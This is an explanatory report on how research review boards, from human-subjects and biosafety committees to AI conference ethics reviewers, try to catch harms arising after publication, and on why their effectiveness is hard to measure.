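# How well research review boards catch harms that come after publication

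## The review boards and the harms in question

In research review, people who are not carrying out a scientific project examine it, either before the work starts or before its results appear. Universities, funding agencies, journals and conferences all do this, mostly to guard against a specific danger. A human-subjects board protects the people who take part in a study, for example, and a biosafety committee keeps pathogens inside the laboratory. But some research causes downstream harm, which happens after publication, when people outside the project use its results, data, code or model maliciously or carelessly.

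Biologists have long argued over how to guard against harms that come after publication. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) examines the growing tension between open publication and national security. Computer scientists took up the question later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on artificial intelligence, began requiring authors to include a statement about the wider consequences of their work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared this rule with older kinds of review in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*.

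### From proposal to publication

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to know how seasonal influenza escapes antibodies from vaccines and past infections. Her team will take blood from 200 volunteers, engineer variants of the virus, and measure which variants the antibodies fail to stop. The team will use those measurements to train a machine-learning model to predict antibody escape based on a virus's genetic sequence. She plans to submit one paper to a biology journal and another to an AI conference, and to post the dataset and model on a public website. This hypothetical project would go before real review boards.

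Review begins before the proposal leaves the university. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, the virologist must judge whether her work could change a biological agent in any of seven dangerous ways, such as making a vaccine less effective, and must attest to her answer in writing. If she thinks it might, she takes the project to her university's dual-use review committee, officially an institutional review entity (IRE). At least five people with expertise in the life sciences sit on it, none with a conflict of interest, and the government encourages universities to add local residents. The committee and the virologist weigh the risks, including damage to society, against the benefits and report to the funding agency, but the committee does not decide on funding. It helps write a plan of safeguards and changes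 to the experiments, which becomes a condition of any grant, and checks at least once a year that the team is following it.

Committees of this kind already existed under a 2014 policy. Their job then was to decide whether a project was dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The committees included non-scientists as well as scientists. For example, the January 2021 roster in Johns Hopkins' *Institutional Review Entity (DURC)* lists a biosafety director, a university lawyer, an export-control officer and two vice provosts alongside a microbiologist and a geneticist.

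The proposal then goes to the funder. For an ordinary grant, the agency asks other scientists to judge the idea's merit, and some agencies also ask about its effects on society. The US National Science Foundation makes "broader impacts" one of its two criteria, though Prunkl and colleagues note that funders tend to word such criteria around benefits and give applicants little reason to mention risks. Pathogen research now gets a separate review. US federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the policy defines as work that makes an agent more harmful in one of the seven ways and could do serious damage to society. Agencies must check the researchers' attestations and search for dangerous work that the university failed to identify. Proposals that might meet the definition go to a single independent third-party body of officials and specialists, in fields from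 microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. Its members recommend for or against funding, within 90 days if possible, and the agency decides.

This new system replaces, among other things, the P3CO framework, a 2017 health department procedure for extra review of work expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before it was funded. Agencies had 90 days from July to set up the third-party body, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees that fit the new definitions. According to the National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency has its own requirements in place.

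Say the grant comes through. Two more boards must agree before anyone draws blood or opens a vial of virus.

The human-subjects board, or institutional review board (IRB), works under the Common Rule, a federal regulation dating from 1991. Under the US health department's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule applies when researchers intervene or interact with people, or when they use private information or specimens from which they could readily identify someone. The virologist therefore needs approval to draw blood, but a colleague who later studies the same samples with the names removed does not.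 The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It judges the risks to the volunteers, but the rule expressly excludes the long-range effects of applying the knowledge.

The engineered virus is the business of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). At present, as NIH (2026) summarises its own guidelines, the trigger is research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at an institution that NIH supports. At UNT Health, a university in Texas, the committee has at least five members; two must come from outside the university to represent the surrounding community, and the biosafety officer always has a seat. Members concern themselves chiefly with containment. In NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and extend them to unmodified human pathogens and toxins, the committee assesses the containment level, the facilities and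 the training of staff, and can approve a project for up to three years. Without that approval the work may not go ahead. (If the team infects ferrets, an animal-care committee must also agree, but its concern is the animals.)

Two years later the virologist has her results and sends the biology paper to a journal. An editor picks outside specialists to review it, then accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. Submission alone triggers this review, and the reviewers look first at whether the science is right. The journal decides whether to check for possible misuse. The US government suggests only that editors "could consider" a more stringent review for manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous gain-of-function work, and it leaves journals to decide whether authors should declare their precautions in a cover letter.

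When a machine-learning paper is submitted to an AI conference, technical reviewers read it first. If one of them flags a concern, a separate group may then read the paper for ethics review. NeurIPS (2026) recruited its ethics reviewers through an open call and asked each to review up to five papers, with a main reviewing period of two weeks in July. Ethics reviewers confirm or reject the flagged concern and suggest ways to reduce the risk, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Their role is advisory, and only the programme committee can accept or reject a paper.

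Other conferences route papers slightly differently. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which serve language technology conferences, require reviewers to justify each flag, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full ethics review. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, a reviewer ticks a box to flag a concern. The programme chairs then study the paper to confirm the concern and may bring in extra reviewers.

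When a board reviews a project matters as much as who sits on the board. Funders and human-subjects boards act early, when the team can still redesign an experiment but nobody knows the results. Conference reviewers, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, see a project after the work is complete. By then the findings are known, and the remaining choices are what to publish and in what form. Once both papers are out and the model is online, anyone can use them, including a vaccine company, a student, a health ministry, or somebody who wants to hurt people. A journal can still attach a warning to an article or retract it, but people who have already read it keep the information.

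### What counts as downstream harm

Several other harms look similar but fall under different systems of control. Harm to participants, for example, comes from the research process. Prunkl and colleagues describe a study of internet censorship, published in 2015, in which researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. Any danger to those people came from taking part in the study, before it was published.

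Laboratory accidents also happen inside the project. A technician who catches influenza from a sample has a laboratory-acquired infection, which institutions would have to report under NIH's proposed rules. Research misconduct, a separate category, consists of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, as when the virologist invents antibody readings. A fraudulent result can mislead a doctor and so injure patients, but that harm comes from the result being false. Downstream harm can follow from research that is honest and correct. For example, making a model of how influenza evades vaccines more accurate would make it more useful to public health and also more dangerous if misused.

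Whether a harm is downstream depends on how it comes about, regardless of who is hurt. If a stranger uses the published dataset to work out which volunteer gave which sample, the harm is downstream even though the injured person is a participant. The Congressional Research Service reports concern that AI and other new technologies are making such re-identification easier. Likewise, if an ill-equipped laboratory abroad rebuilds one of the variants from the paper and lets it escape, that laboratory's accident is also a downstream harm of the original project.

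Downstream users can do harm deliberately or carelessly, and a reviewer has to think differently about each. Someone might deliberately use the escape model to make a vaccine fail. To foresee that, a reviewer has to imagine an adversary and have some idea of their skill and equipment. A health ministry might carelessly use the same model, trained on the blood of 200 adults from one city, to choose a vaccine for children on another continent. To foresee that, a reviewer has to know how institutions adopt tools and where the data are sparse. The remedies also differ, because a clear statement of the model's limits may stop the ministry but would do little to deter a saboteur.

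Dual-use rules in the life sciences were developed mainly to address deliberate misuse. NeurIPS has asked about both misuse and failure from the start. In 2020 its organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The later NeurIPS guidelines also cover both, with weapons, misinformation and deepfakes under safety and security, and separate headings for unrepresentative data and for discrimination.

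Whether researchers publish an idea or release an artefact, such as a dataset, a piece of software or a trained model, also matters. The biology paper conveys ideas. A reader needs training, materials and probably a laboratory to exploit them, but nobody can take them back once the paper has circulated. The model is an artefact, and a user can run it without understanding how the team built it, but its makers have more choices about release. They can ask users to register, keep the model on their own server and answer queries one at a time, or leave out part of the data. They have far fewer choices once other people have copies.

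Johns Hopkins applied a definition of dual-use research of concern that is broad enough to cover both, since it includes "knowledge, information, products, or technologies". Under its 2026 policy, the US government counts an information hazard, meaning a danger that arises because certain knowledge helps people do harm, among the possible damage to society. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such computation. So the engineered variants in the virologist's project could trigger the prohibition, but work on the model alone generally would not.

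### Four conditions for catching a harm

For a board to prevent a downstream harm, four things have to go right. The harm must fall within the board's remit, the harms its rules allow or require it to consider. The project must be referred to the board. Someone there must recognise the harm. And the resulting flag, a recorded judgement that the project needs ethical or dual-use scrutiny, must affect what happens next.

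Review of the influenza project could fail at any of these points. A member of the human-subjects board might see at once that the model could help someone defeat a vaccine, but that risk is outside the board's remit. Referral can fail even when a board's remit is wide. Under the 2014 policy, the dual-use review committee existed to consider misuse, but researchers had to notify it only when they worked with one of fifteen listed agents and toxins. The list in Johns Hopkins' guidance includes highly pathogenic avian influenza and the reconstructed 1918 strain but not seasonal influenza, so the virologist would not have had to refer her project.

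Whether a reviewer recognizes a potential harm depends on their expertise. A machine-learning specialist may find nothing odd in a model that scores viral sequences, because they know the method but not the biology. A microbiologist may understand the virus but miss how much laboratory work the model would save an amateur.

A review board changes what outsiders can later use when it requires changes to an experiment, requires a smaller release or refuses funding. Adding a paragraph about possible misuse may make readers more careful, but the model remains just as easy to download. Rejecting a paper also achieves little if the researchers have already posted the paper and the model online.

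A board stops a harm only if all four conditions hold, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition held 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones had held. The board would then stop about 41 per cent of the harms (0.8⁴). For the same reason, expert reviewers cannot help a board that never receives the dangerous projects.

A second board may catch a harm that the first one missed, but only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. If the virologist attests, wrongly but in good faith, that her work could not produce any of the seven dangerous outcomes, the proposal may never reach her university's dual-use review committee or the third-party body in Washington. The US government therefore requires several checks on her answer. A designated university official must certify that every application for federal funds is accurate, and the university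 must attest that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's attestation is correct. Agencies must then look for risky work that both the researcher and the university overlooked, and the third-party body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year.

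## What it would take to show that a board catches harms

If a university's dual-use review committee flags three projects in a year, researchers there may have proposed only three dangerous projects, or they may have proposed thirty and the committee missed 27. A low count therefore proves neither success nor failure. The same problem arose early on with human-subjects boards. In a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, 34 per cent had never changed or rejected a project, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. Those boards may have reviewed the work of unusually careful researchers, or their members may have approved projects without scrutinizing them.

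### Sensitivity, false positives and base rates

A board's sensitivity is the share of harmful projects that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless projects that it flags. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is the share of all projects that are harmful.

In an invented example, a board reviews 10,000 projects, 10 of which would lead to serious misuse. It flags 60 per cent of those 10 and 3 per cent of the rest.

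| | Would lead to serious misuse | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | about 300 | about 306 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 9,690 | about 9,694 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The board judges most projects correctly, but only 6 of its 306 flags, about 2 per cent, are correct, because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Flagging every dangerous project would raise that share only to about 3 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.3 per cent instead would raise it to about 17 per cent.

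Although 300 of the 306 flagged projects are harmless, a flagged project is about 20 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, and specialists can look closely at 306 projects far more easily than at 10,000. So many false alarms are easier to tolerate if a flag leads to a phone call to the researcher than if it leads to a year's delay.

The rarity of dangerous projects also makes a board's sensitivity hard to estimate. Even if someone identified all ten dangerous projects and found that the board had caught six of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 26 to 88 per cent.

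### Why nobody can fill in the table

In practice, nobody has the full list of harmful projects. An evaluator can usually start only with the projects that the board flagged and add any misses that come to light. If one of the four missed projects in the example becomes known, the board seems to have caught six out of seven, or 86 per cent. Incomplete lists like this make sensitivity look too high. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) wrote "we don't know what we missed" about the papers that should have gone to ethics review.

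Delayed misuse and secret misuse are both undercounted. Someone may misuse a result decades after publication, or do so at once and hide it. Until the misuse is discovered, a project that the board missed counts as harmless. The share of correct flags also looks too low, because a flagged project that went ahead and led to secret misuse looks like a false alarm. Figures for recent years are the most misleading, so a board can appear to be improving merely because misuse of its latest projects has had less time to occur or be discovered.

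Harms that a board prevents leave no trace, so counting actual misuses can make the board look less effective than it is. If a board stops six dangerous projects but approves four others that are later misused, an evaluator who counts misuses will find only those four. The board's sensitivity will then appear to be zero, and the six projects it correctly stopped will look like false positives.

Comparing harms before and after a board was created does not separate the board's effect from that of other changes over the same period. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, observed that the abuses that led to human-subjects boards seem to have become rarer. But it could not say how much of the decline was due to the boards, because researchers are also better educated and research is more open.

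SACHRP suggested that separating these causes would take a randomised trial or a similar tool. For downstream harm, the trial would have to be very large. With the invented figures, 10,000 unreviewed projects would lead to about ten misuses, and 10,000 reviewed projects would lead to about four if every flag stopped a project. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The trial would also deliberately leave 10,000 projects unreviewed.

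Deterrence is even harder to count. A researcher who expects a refusal may drop a dangerous idea before writing it down. If five dangerous projects disappeared this way in the example, review would have stopped 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent, but the recorded rate would still be 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Researchers are also most likely to drop the most obviously dangerous ideas. The remaining proposals are harder to judge, so a board that deters well may have lower measured sensitivity.

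Some projects that a board appears to deter only move elsewhere. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, noted that researchers planning AIDS vaccine trials were tempted to run them in developing countries, where they need not worry about community advisory boards. Counting a relocated project as a prevented one overstates what the board achieved. Boards can also deter researchers from harmless and valuable work, and no false-positive rate includes those losses. Rosnow and colleagues argued that a decision not to do a study needs an ethical justification as much as a decision to do it.

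Human-subjects boards should be the easiest to evaluate, because the people at risk are known and most of the harm happens during the study. Yet official bodies called for better measures of these boards' performance in 1998, 2001, 2011 and 2023 (Fernandez 2024). The 2023 call came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. According to its report, *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 US boards and inspect some for compliance, but neither had assessed how well review protects participants. At a meeting the agencies held in response, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official said that no validated measures existed (OHRP and FDA, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024). GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented because the agencies had consulted experts, although the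 health department had adopted no new approach.

### Ranking the usable evidence

Seeded test cases give the best evidence of whether reviewers recognise a harm. An evaluator invents some dangerous projects and some harmless ones, mixes them in with the real submissions, and counts how many of each the reviewers flag. Because the evaluator knows which projects are dangerous, they can measure both sensitivity and the false-positive rate without waiting for a misuse.

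Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz came close to this design in 1982. They sent the same three protocols to boards at 32 major universities, and 22 boards agreed to review them. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' summary, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently find the same faults. The chair of one participating board then protested that judging scientific design was not a board's job. In any such test, if the planted flaw lies outside the board's remit, a miss does not show whether the members could have recognised it.

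GAO ran a more elaborate test between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a medical-device company, a device to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They submitted the plan to three independent boards, which are private boards outside the institutions whose research they review. GAO had chosen boards with relatively light initial paperwork. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

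One board voted unanimously to approve the trial after asking for minor edits, such as a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Members had accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, which they could have checked in a public database. The other two boards asked for material the investigators could not supply, including results from the supposed animal tests and a diagram for recording incisions, so GAO withdrew the plan. A member of one of these two boards called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or CV. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by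 approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

GAO's test measured whether boards notice danger to participants and fraud by applicants, and did not involve misuse of results. Two of the three boards refused the device, but a sample that small is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent, even if GAO had picked the boards at random. GAO sent no harmless protocol for comparison, so the test gives no false-positive rate. Because GAO submitted the plan itself, the test also provides no evidence about dangerous projects that never reach a board.

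GAO also created a fictitious review board, whose address was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!". The health department registered it, and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. A strict board can't protect people from an applicant who can choose a different board.

A seeded test for downstream harm could use pairs of proposals that are identical except that one would produce something easy to misuse. Lemmon and Smith (2026) describe a study with a similar design in *Perceived Risk and Review Decisions for Politically Sensitive Research Protocols*. They planned to send boards in Texas the same set of matched protocols, differing only in how politically sensitive the topic was, and expected the sensitive versions to meet more resistance. According to Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research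 in higher ed*, Stephen Ceci and colleagues found tentative evidence in 1985 that boards blocked politically sensitive research more often than similar research on less sensitive topics.

Duplicate independent review ranks next. It uses realistic projects, but there is no known correct decision to compare the boards' decisions against. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted one protocol to 12 British ethics committees whose members did not know that others were reading it. The trial concerned whether to feed premature babies during blood transfusions. Nine committees approved it. Three rejected it because it would enrol babies unless their parents objected, and they considered this opt-out consent invalid. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, and the volunteers may not be typical.

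Committees also differ in what they notice. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of 15 English committees that had all reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine committees gave provisional opinions and six gave unfavourable ones. Of the 130 themes found in the minutes, only eight came up in more than half of the committees.

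SACHRP regards some disagreement as legitimate, since boards may weigh ethical principles differently. But on a factual question, such as whether an experiment would help a virus resist a vaccine, opposite answers cannot both be right, so disagreement limits how accurate the boards can be as a group. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that duplicate committees at NeurIPS flagged 23 and 22 of the same 882 papers, with only three in common. Agreement is weaker evidence about accuracy, because reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes.

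If two boards review the same projects independently, their results can be used to estimate how many dangerous projects both missed. Suppose one board finds six, the other finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second board has found half of the first board's six, so its five are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are ten dangerous projects (6 × 5 ÷ 3), including two that both boards missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But if both boards tend to miss the same kinds of project, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small, so both boards will seem to catch a larger share of dangerous projects than they do.

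A second panel can also re-read projects that a board has approved. A US advisory committee on radiation experiments did this in the 1990s with 125 federally funded protocols. Its reviewers rated 14 per cent of them 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of ethical concern, according to the National Academies. A second review can show what the board missed, provided that the second panel is right.

Audits of referrals check for dangerous projects that never reached the board. They matter because a board's sensitivity measures only how well it handles the projects it receives. If a board catches six of the ten dangerous projects it receives, but ten others never arrive, the system as a whole has caught 30 per cent. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers ran keyword searches late in the process and found papers that reviewers should have flagged. GAO's audits of federal pathogen review have also dealt with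 referral. Random audits can estimate how often referral fails, but they can easily miss rare harms. In the invented example, auditors who re-examined a quarter of the unflagged projects with perfect judgement would still miss all four dangerous ones almost a third of the time. An audit also cannot show what the board would have done with the projects it never saw.

Tracing a known harm back to the review it passed can show exactly where the review failed, but not how often the board catches harms. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects he suffered, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them. Because such an investigation starts from a failure, it cannot show how many similar projects the board stopped. Investigators who know the outcome may also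 find the danger more obvious than it was at the time. Luke Gelinas, a senior board chair at the review company Advarra, warned at the 2024 meeting that harm can follow a good review by bad luck and that a careless review may lead to no harm.

Surveys of board members can show what members think their remit is, whether they have enough time, and what expertise they lack. They are poor evidence of harms caught, because members rarely learn what they missed. In a mid-1970s survey, between 96 and 99 per cent of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. But in the same study, the boards' changes to consent forms made no significant difference to how readable or complete the forms were.

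## Human-subjects boards and the rule against weighing long-range effects

Under federal regulation, most downstream harm falls outside the responsibility of America's human-subjects boards. Section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule allows a board to approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. But when it weighs the risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

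This makes the comparison lopsided. Elisa Hurley, who directed PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research oversight, explained in its *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* that the knowledge a study hopes to produce counts in its favour, but careless or unscrupulous use of that knowledge does not count against it. The virologist's board could give her credit for better vaccines but could not consider how her model might be misused.

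The regulation does not define "long-range". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, boards generally interpret the rule to mean that they should not review a project's risks to society.

### Why the rule exists

The rule's wording goes back to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Report and Recommendations* (1978). Congress had created the commission in 1974, after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The health department put the rule into its regulations in 1981, and federal agencies kept it in the Common Rule of 1991 and its 2018 revision.

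The commission was dealing with a system designed for medicine. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, Schrag traces the boards to the rapid growth of medical research after the Second World War. He argues that federal officials then extended them to the social sciences based on generalities and hypothetical cases, without considering alternatives. In a drug trial, most of the danger comes from the drug. A study of welfare or policing may pose little danger to the people interviewed and still have large effects if a legislature acts on it. A board free to weigh those effects could block the study because its members disliked the likely conclusion.

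In the 1985 experiment by Stephen Ceci and colleagues, boards that rejected politically sensitive proposals most often cited the political impact of the likely findings, although the rule already barred them from considering it. The fear that boards would censor research was therefore realistic, but the rule did not stop them from doing so.

A board's parent institution may also have a stake in the results. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* discusses a committee at the Massachusetts health department that controls access to the state's cancer registry. A study of pollution and cancer might oblige the department to act, so the committee could have a reason to obstruct the study. The paper cites the long-range clause to argue that such a committee should have a narrow role.

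Board members also often lack the knowledge to predict how others will use a result. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), researchers in the European Union who study how the internet works described their dealings with ethics boards. One said most boards they knew "don't have the knowledge to check this". In another case, the board looked only for problems typical of psychology experiments and overlooked the danger to people living under repressive governments. Researchers may also need approval before they know what they will find.

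The risk that boards would censor research is a stronger reason for the rule than their lack of expertise. A board can recruit or consult specialists, but even the best specialists would not reassure a sociologist who expects the board to dislike her conclusions.

### The case for a wider remit

Hurley's main objection is that the rule fits artificial intelligence badly. People whose records are used to train a model usually run a small risk, chiefly that someone will re-identify them. The people the model is later used on face a more serious risk. She cites an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because its designers had used past spending on health care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them.

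That design decision led directly to the harm. The hospitals used the tool for its intended purpose, and a reviewer who asked how its designers had measured need might have spotted the problem. However, many such tools are commercial products built on company data, so a university board would not see them, however broad its remit.

Others want boards to consider the full social impact of research. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* argues for this in the case of portable brain scanners, which let researchers work in remote communities and outside hospitals. According to Stanford, Microsoft's research ethics programme already reviews risks to society by including them in its definition of "human subjects". A company can write its own definition, but an American university must apply the federal rule to federally funded studies.

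Removing the clause would not bring every risky project before a board. In Britain, university policies determine which projects need ethics review, according to *Pushing the Limits* (2026), a study of computing research with heavy environmental effects. Such a project may go unreviewed unless something else about it, such as the use of human participants, triggers review.

In the United States, SACHRP has tried to widen the boards' responsibilities while leaving the clause in place. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) considers people who are not subjects of a study but whom it could harm, such as a participant's sexual partner, who might catch an infection, or a community that the findings might stigmatise. The regulations barely mention such people. Boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, and separate rules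 protect fetuses and newborns. The US government set a precedent for going further when, from 1975, it paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably contracted syphilis through the men in the Tuskegee study.

SACHRP found that many boards already consider such risks, and recommended that all boards do so when the risk is more than minimal. It proposed deciding which harms count by their probability, magnitude, foreseeability and "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm stems from the research.

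The committee illustrated causal proximity with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider whether the study might stigmatise the families of other young offenders, because the stigma would follow directly from the research or its publication. It should ignore the possibility that the findings might lead officials to put such families under surveillance or force them into boot-camp programmes, because that depends on what officials decide later.

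SACHRP distinguishes causal proximity from likelihood, so a harm can be highly probable and still too remote for a board to consider. Most downstream harm is too remote because it happens only when someone else uses the results. A board following the recommendations would ask whether the virologist's volunteers could infect their families, but would ignore a saboteur's use of her model, however likely. Re-identification is a partial exception. In the committee's example of research on a cluster of teenage suicides, boards should consider whether the published data would expose grieving families, but not whether an insurer would then refuse them life insurance.

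The limits reflect a worry about overreach, as SACHRP acknowledged complaints that boards are becoming responsible "for all things ethical" and that this "mission creep" takes time from protecting participants. It advised boards to leave specialised risks to other bodies, such as radiation safety and biosafety committees, and called the long-range clause "a useful boundary". This division works only if some other body covers the remaining harms. The committee conceded that publishing research that uses no identifiable data can harm whole groups without any board having reviewed the work. It assigned responsibility for preventing such harm to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others.

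### Why much AI research never reaches a board

Letting boards weigh long-range effects would also not change which projects are sent to them. Hurley explains that AI developers often train models on de-identified health records or public material such as social media posts. Although these data come from people, using them often does not count as human-subjects research, or qualifies for an exemption. Companies that use their own data may not fall under the rule at all.

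Whether a project counts as human-subjects research also depends on its research question. *ESR* (2021), by the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, reports that the university's boards exclude projects that study an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Most AI research at Stanford therefore goes ahead without their review.

A survey of people who work on language technology suggests that access to an ethics board does not solve the problem of misuse. Of the 256 people who opened the survey, reported in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), 48 completed it, almost all from Europe and North America. About 77 per cent of respondents thought malicious reuse was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Most had access to an ethics board, yet only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institution's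 support in preventing misuse. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent it. Those who completed the survey may care about the subject more than their colleagues do.

### What studies of the boards have measured

Researchers have studied human-subjects boards for half a century without finding out how much harm they prevent. In a 2011 systematic review, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady examined 43 empirical studies of American boards. Most covered the boards' membership and procedures, the time approval takes, or the differences between boards reviewing the same protocol. They found little evidence on whether review protects participants, and GAO found the same gap in 2023.

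One obstacle to evaluating boards is the lack of an agreed standard for a good decision. According to *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, a board's main output is its judgements about ethical acceptability, but the quality of those judgements is hard to assess. The principles behind the rules can conflict, and they do not settle every case. Evaluators tend to measure what is easy to count, such as days to approval.

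None of the evaluations described so far measured downstream harm. The long-range clause gives evaluators little reason to try, because a board that ignored such harm would be following the rule. Boards also learn little from experience, since they normally approve studies before the results exist. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that review before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and they propose a second review afterwards. Reviewing finished projects could reveal misuse that a board had no chance to see. It would come too late for those projects, but it could help the board judge later ones.

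### Three disputed projects

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford reported training a classifier to infer sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it identified the gay man 81 per cent of the time. According to PRIM&R, critics warned that repressive governments could use such technology where homosexuality is dangerous or illegal.

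Stanford's human-subjects board had approved the study. After the outcry, the journal that had accepted the paper looked into the ethical review and went ahead with publication. The board had applied the Common Rule as written. The photographs were already public, and the danger that worried critics would come from other people building or using similar tools. Wang and Kosinski had seen that danger and presented the paper as a warning about it. Better foresight would not have given the board grounds to refuse, because the danger was outside what it was allowed to consider. Refusal might have achieved little anyway, since they had used widely available methods that a government could apply to its own photographs.

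A series of Chinese studies in forensic genetics also had ethics approval. Some were on Tibetans and other minorities, and some had authors from the police. Yves Moreau, an engineer at KU Leuven in Belgium, complained to journals that people under heavy police surveillance cannot freely refuse to give DNA, and that the research could help the state monitor them. In February 2024 the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from China. One was a study of 120 people in Lhasa. Its authors had reported written consent and approval from a university ethics committee.

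The journal cited inconsistencies between the consent documents and the published research as its reason for the retractions. Any ethics committee should check consent because it protects participants, so these approvals look doubtful even under a narrow remit. The American clause did not bind the Chinese committees. The journal did not cite Moreau's other complaint, about surveillance of people who had never given a sample. The retractions came years after publication, when police laboratories could already have used the results.

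A University of Cambridge ethics committee rejected a 2015 application from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, to use Facebook data in academic research, according to documents that the *Guardian* reported on in April 2018. A personality app had collected the data from the people who installed it and from their Facebook friends. The committee objected that the friends had not properly consented.

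When the university committee refused to let Kogan use the Facebook data in his research, his private company had already gathered it and supplied it to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The committee had no power over what the company had done. The refusal shows that a board can recognise a serious problem with consent, but it is not evidence that the committee foresaw political misuse, and it came too late to prevent any.

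### Stanford's attempt to fill the gap

In 2020 Stanford created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider the harms that its human-subjects board leaves out. The panel began by reviewing proposals for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release the funds until applicants have completed the review. Researchers who object to the review can look for funding elsewhere, which is why Bernstein and colleagues argue that the panel does not threaten academic freedom.

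Applicants add a statement to their proposal, typically about a page for a small grant. They describe the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about them. The organisers began requiring applicants to say how they would address the risks after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. The institute first judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it wants to fund. At least two panel members, one from the general field and one from another discipline, read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then discusses the most worrying cases. It can clear a project, ask for a written response or a conversation, or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

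Public funders have taken a similar approach. In Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants completed a checklist, two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases received a fuller assessment.

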